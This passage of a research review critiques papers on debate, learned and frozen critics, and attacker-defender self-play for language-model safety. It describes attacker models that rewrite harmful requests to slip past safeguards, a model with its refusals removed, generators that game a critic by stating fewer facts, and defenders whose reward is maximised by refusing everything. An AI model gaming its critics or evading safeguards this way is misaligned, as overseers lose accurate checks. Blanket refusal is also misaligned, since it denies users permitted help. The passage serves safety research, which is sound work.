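None of those experiments used the game for which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved their honesty theorem. Guan and Hou (2026) tried to use it in *When Debate Fails*. In their version, a prover breaks a claim into subclaims and an estimator gives each subclaim a probability. Both started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model. The claims were answers to multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. A larger model, the oracle, decided whether the simplest subclaims were true.

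The training did not work. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly below zero. In a sample debate from a later run with a 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator rated nearly all of them close to 50%.

Guan and Hou conclude that the players converge to degenerate strategies or to equilibria that carry no information, but their measurements support a simpler explanation, that the prover hardly changed and so did not converge to anything. Its divergence from the original model stayed almost flat throughout training, and they say that a frozen prover would probably have done about as well. An estimator that answers 50% to everything may be in a babbling equilibrium, but it may also be unable to follow a long passage.

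Guan and Hou also describe the failures as "structural rather than artifacts of scale or implementation fidelity". Their design can't establish that, because the prover may have had too little training. The main run lasted up to 100 iterations and updated the prover on every fifth, so at most 20 times. The language model mentioned earlier, which learned to exploit a frozen opponent in a bargaining game, showed no sign of doing so for about 50 steps. Guan and Hou also tried models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and these failed to learn too, which is some evidence for their claim. But the 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 iterations, so the larger models may also have had too little training. The paper lists model scale among its limitations.

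The game also differed from the theorem's zero-sum game because Guan and Hou trained the estimator on the oracle's labels, with a penalty equal to the squared difference between its probability and the truth. This is ordinary supervised learning, and an estimator that can't do it would be a poor opponent under any incentives. A prover whose subclaims drift away from the question doesn't meet the theorem's conditions either, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

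The experiment is evidence that small models can't yet play this game, but it leaves open what behavior capable models would settle into. To attribute the failure to the incentives, researchers would need to show first that each model can do its job when trained alone, and then that learning fails when the two train together. Guan and Hou propose a similar sequence as future work. They would check the oracle, train the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, and only then let the two models adapt to each other.

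### Does the critic need to learn?

Developers could avoid much of the convergence problem by using a fixed critic, because only one player would be learning. The evidence is divided on whether a fixed critic works as well as a trained one.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this problem without training any models. It used 28 questions covering programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. For each question, it sampled 50 solutions from the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, or about 52,500 pieces of text per question. A weaker model then judged the resulting debates.

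To imitate training, the group gives more weight to text that wins. If a player draws $n$ times from a pool of $N$ and keeps the highest-scoring draw, it ends up with the item that ranks $r$ from the bottom with probability

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^{n} - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^{n}.$$

With $N = 50$ and $n = 10$, the top item comes up 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw. The group first chooses critiques this way, to hurt each solution as much as possible, and then chooses the solutions that hold up best against them. Using a separate $n$ for each player lets the group strengthen one without changing the other.

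When solutions competed for the judge's approval without a critic, stronger selection sometimes made them less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this on the programming questions. Strengthening the critic as well did not significantly change accuracy in any of the three subjects. Arcadia Alignment calls the result inconclusive because its estimates get noisier as selection gets stronger. According to a follow-up comment under the group's post, extra critiques did help when the judge's scores were averaged over all of them. Selecting the most damaging critique added little to the benefit of averaging, except on programming questions with a rebuttal.

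One of the group's examples shows that selecting for winning critiques can favour one that contains an error. A program had to calculate how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two neighbours, its formula gives 6, but the right answer is 5. From the centre, the walk reaches one neighbour in one step and then needs four more on average, because each two-step trip back through the centre has an even chance of reaching the other. The judge put the program's chance of being correct at 59% after reading a critique that accepted 6, and at zero after reading one that gave the answer as 4. The judge was right to reject the program, but it relied on a critique that also gave a wrong answer.

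Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, conclude the opposite, that the critic should learn. Their critic names one likely error in the generator's output, such as a false date in a biography or an input that breaks a program. An external tool then checks whether the error is real, so the critic does not have to persuade anybody. The critic wins if the error is real and the generator wins if it isn't, so the critic gains nothing from a harsh but groundless critique.

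Qwen3-4B was trained to write eight-sentence biographies against a critic that also learned and, separately, against a frozen critic. The table gives average counts per biography.

| Critic | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

The model trained against the frozen critic did slightly better on the paper's main measure, the share of facts that are correct. Wu and colleagues call this improvement superficial because the model achieved it by stating fewer facts. That is fair if readers want full biographies, but the game does not reward completeness. If each fact is independently correct with probability 0.95 and the critic finds every error, a biography with 20 facts has a 36% chance of passing, and one with 10 facts has a 60% chance. The game could therefore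 have an equilibrium in which the model writes short, safe biographies.

The gain in final quality was also small in programming. On HumanEval, a standard test with 164 problems, the model scored 93.3% after training with a learning critic and 92.1% with a frozen one, a difference of two problems.

The frozen critic's decline is better evidence. The share of its proposed tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds as the generator learned to avoid what the critic tested for. The trained critic's share stayed above 39%. Consistent with this, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that debates against a frozen critic did no better than training without an opponent.

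Arcadia Alignment's method could not have detected this kind of decline. Its solver only picks from a fixed pool of solutions to one question, so, as the group acknowledges, it can't learn to evade a critic across many questions. A frozen critic may therefore be adequate for a short run and fail in a long one. The payoffs also differ. More training makes a critic better at finding real errors if a tool checks its claims, but better at persuasion if it only has to convince a judge. Only the tool-checked setup gives a clear reason to expect that better play by both sides will make the results more accurate. That requires a reliable checker, and when Wu and colleagues replaced the checker's verdicts with random ones, the model ended up worse than before training.

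### Attackers and defenders

In safety training, the opponent is an attacker that tries to make a language model misbehave. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, use a single model for both roles. As the attacker, it turns a harmful request into a prompt designed to get past the model's safeguards. As the defender, it answers that prompt. A judge scores the answer from 1, a safe refusal, to 5, full compliance, and the rewards are

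$$r_{\text{att}} = \frac{\text{score} - 1}{4}, \qquad r_{\text{def}} = \frac{5 - \text{score}}{4}.$$

The two always add to 1. Wang and colleagues say that this keeps self-play stable and forces the model into an equilibrium between attack and defence. Complementary rewards don't guarantee either, as the game $xy$ showed. Their stated objective is also not the game they describe. It asks one set of weights to maximise the average of $\lambda r_{\text{att}} + r_{\text{def}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the importance of attack. Since the rewards add to 1, this is equal to

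$$\lambda + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{def}}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, every policy gets the same score. With a smaller $\lambda$, the model scores highest by defending well and writing weak attacks. Training becomes adversarial only if each update uses only the attacker's reward for the attack prompt and only the defender's reward for the answer. Training then settles at a point that does not maximize the stated objective, so improvement on that objective can't show that training has converged.

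Training with this method cut the success rates of six kinds of attack against Qwen2.5-7B from between 39% and 95% to between 1.3% and 3%. The system also stores old failures and returns to the worst and least practised ones, which may help it remember how to handle earlier attacks. But all its training requests are harmful, so a defender that refuses everything gets full reward against any attacker. Refusing everything is therefore a global equilibrium, though few developers would want it. Low attack success rates can't distinguish this outcome from the intended behaviour, so developers also need to test the model on harmless requests.

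In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) include harmless requests in training and reject both of the other design choices. They argue against shared weights because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe to deploy as the defender. Sharing may also teach the attacker to refuse, which ends the game without making the defender stronger. They had a similar problem with the standard Llama 3.1 8B, which would not write attacks, so they used a copy with its refusals removed. Sharing weights causes less trouble in debate, since solving a problem and finding mistakes in a solution require similar skills.

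Paulus and colleagues argue against zero-sum rewards, in which the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. With such rewards, the attacker can win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a safe one. They give the attacker a narrower aim instead.

| Original request | Defender's aim | Attacker's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Offer safe, related information instead | Get the defender to comply |
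| Harmless | Answer helpfully | Get the defender to deflect |

The attacker must now make one kind of request look like the other, and it gets no extra reward for gibberish. However, the guarantees for zero-sum games, such as all equilibria having the same value, no longer apply.

Paulus and colleagues offer a different guarantee, that their game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Each player pays a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from its reference model, the model it started from. If the defender's policy is a table with a separate entry for each prompt $x$, its best reply to each prompt doesn't depend on what else the attacker sends:

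$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $R$ is the defender's reward for the answer $y$. With the defender's policy fixed, the attacker also has a single best policy, so there is only one equilibrium.

The argument has two gaps. First, a network can't adjust its reply to each prompt independently. A change in weights that improves one reply can worsen another, so the best weights depend on which prompts the attacker sends. Second, the derivation lets the defender's best reply depend on the original request, although the defender sees only the rewritten prompt. Suppose the attacker rewrites requests from burglars and hobbyists into the same question about how locks work, and answering a burglar is as bad as deflecting a hobbyist. The defender should answer if most of the people asking are hobbyists and deflect if most are burglars. Its best reply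 therefore depends on the attacker's policy, and the proof of uniqueness fails.

Even where the proof holds, the penalty affects the equilibrium. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and a good answer earns 1 point more than any other. If the reference model gives the good answer 1% of the time, the equilibrium policy gives it 99.6% of the time. If the reference model gives it one time in a million, a defender could reach the equilibrium exactly and still give the good answer only about 2% of the time.

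A unique equilibrium does not guarantee that training converges, since the game with payoff $xy$ also has only one equilibrium and training can fail to converge there. Paulus and colleagues found training considerably more stable when they generated the prompts and answers with a running average of each model's weights instead of the latest weights. This suggests that the updates did not settle reliably without averaging.

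As evidence of success, they report that their defender leads on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and withstands strong adaptive attacks better than earlier defended models. Adaptive attacks are the more relevant test because they respond to the defender much as a new opponent would. But the results of these attacks give only a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve, and they don't show whether the trained attacker could have gained by changing its own policy.
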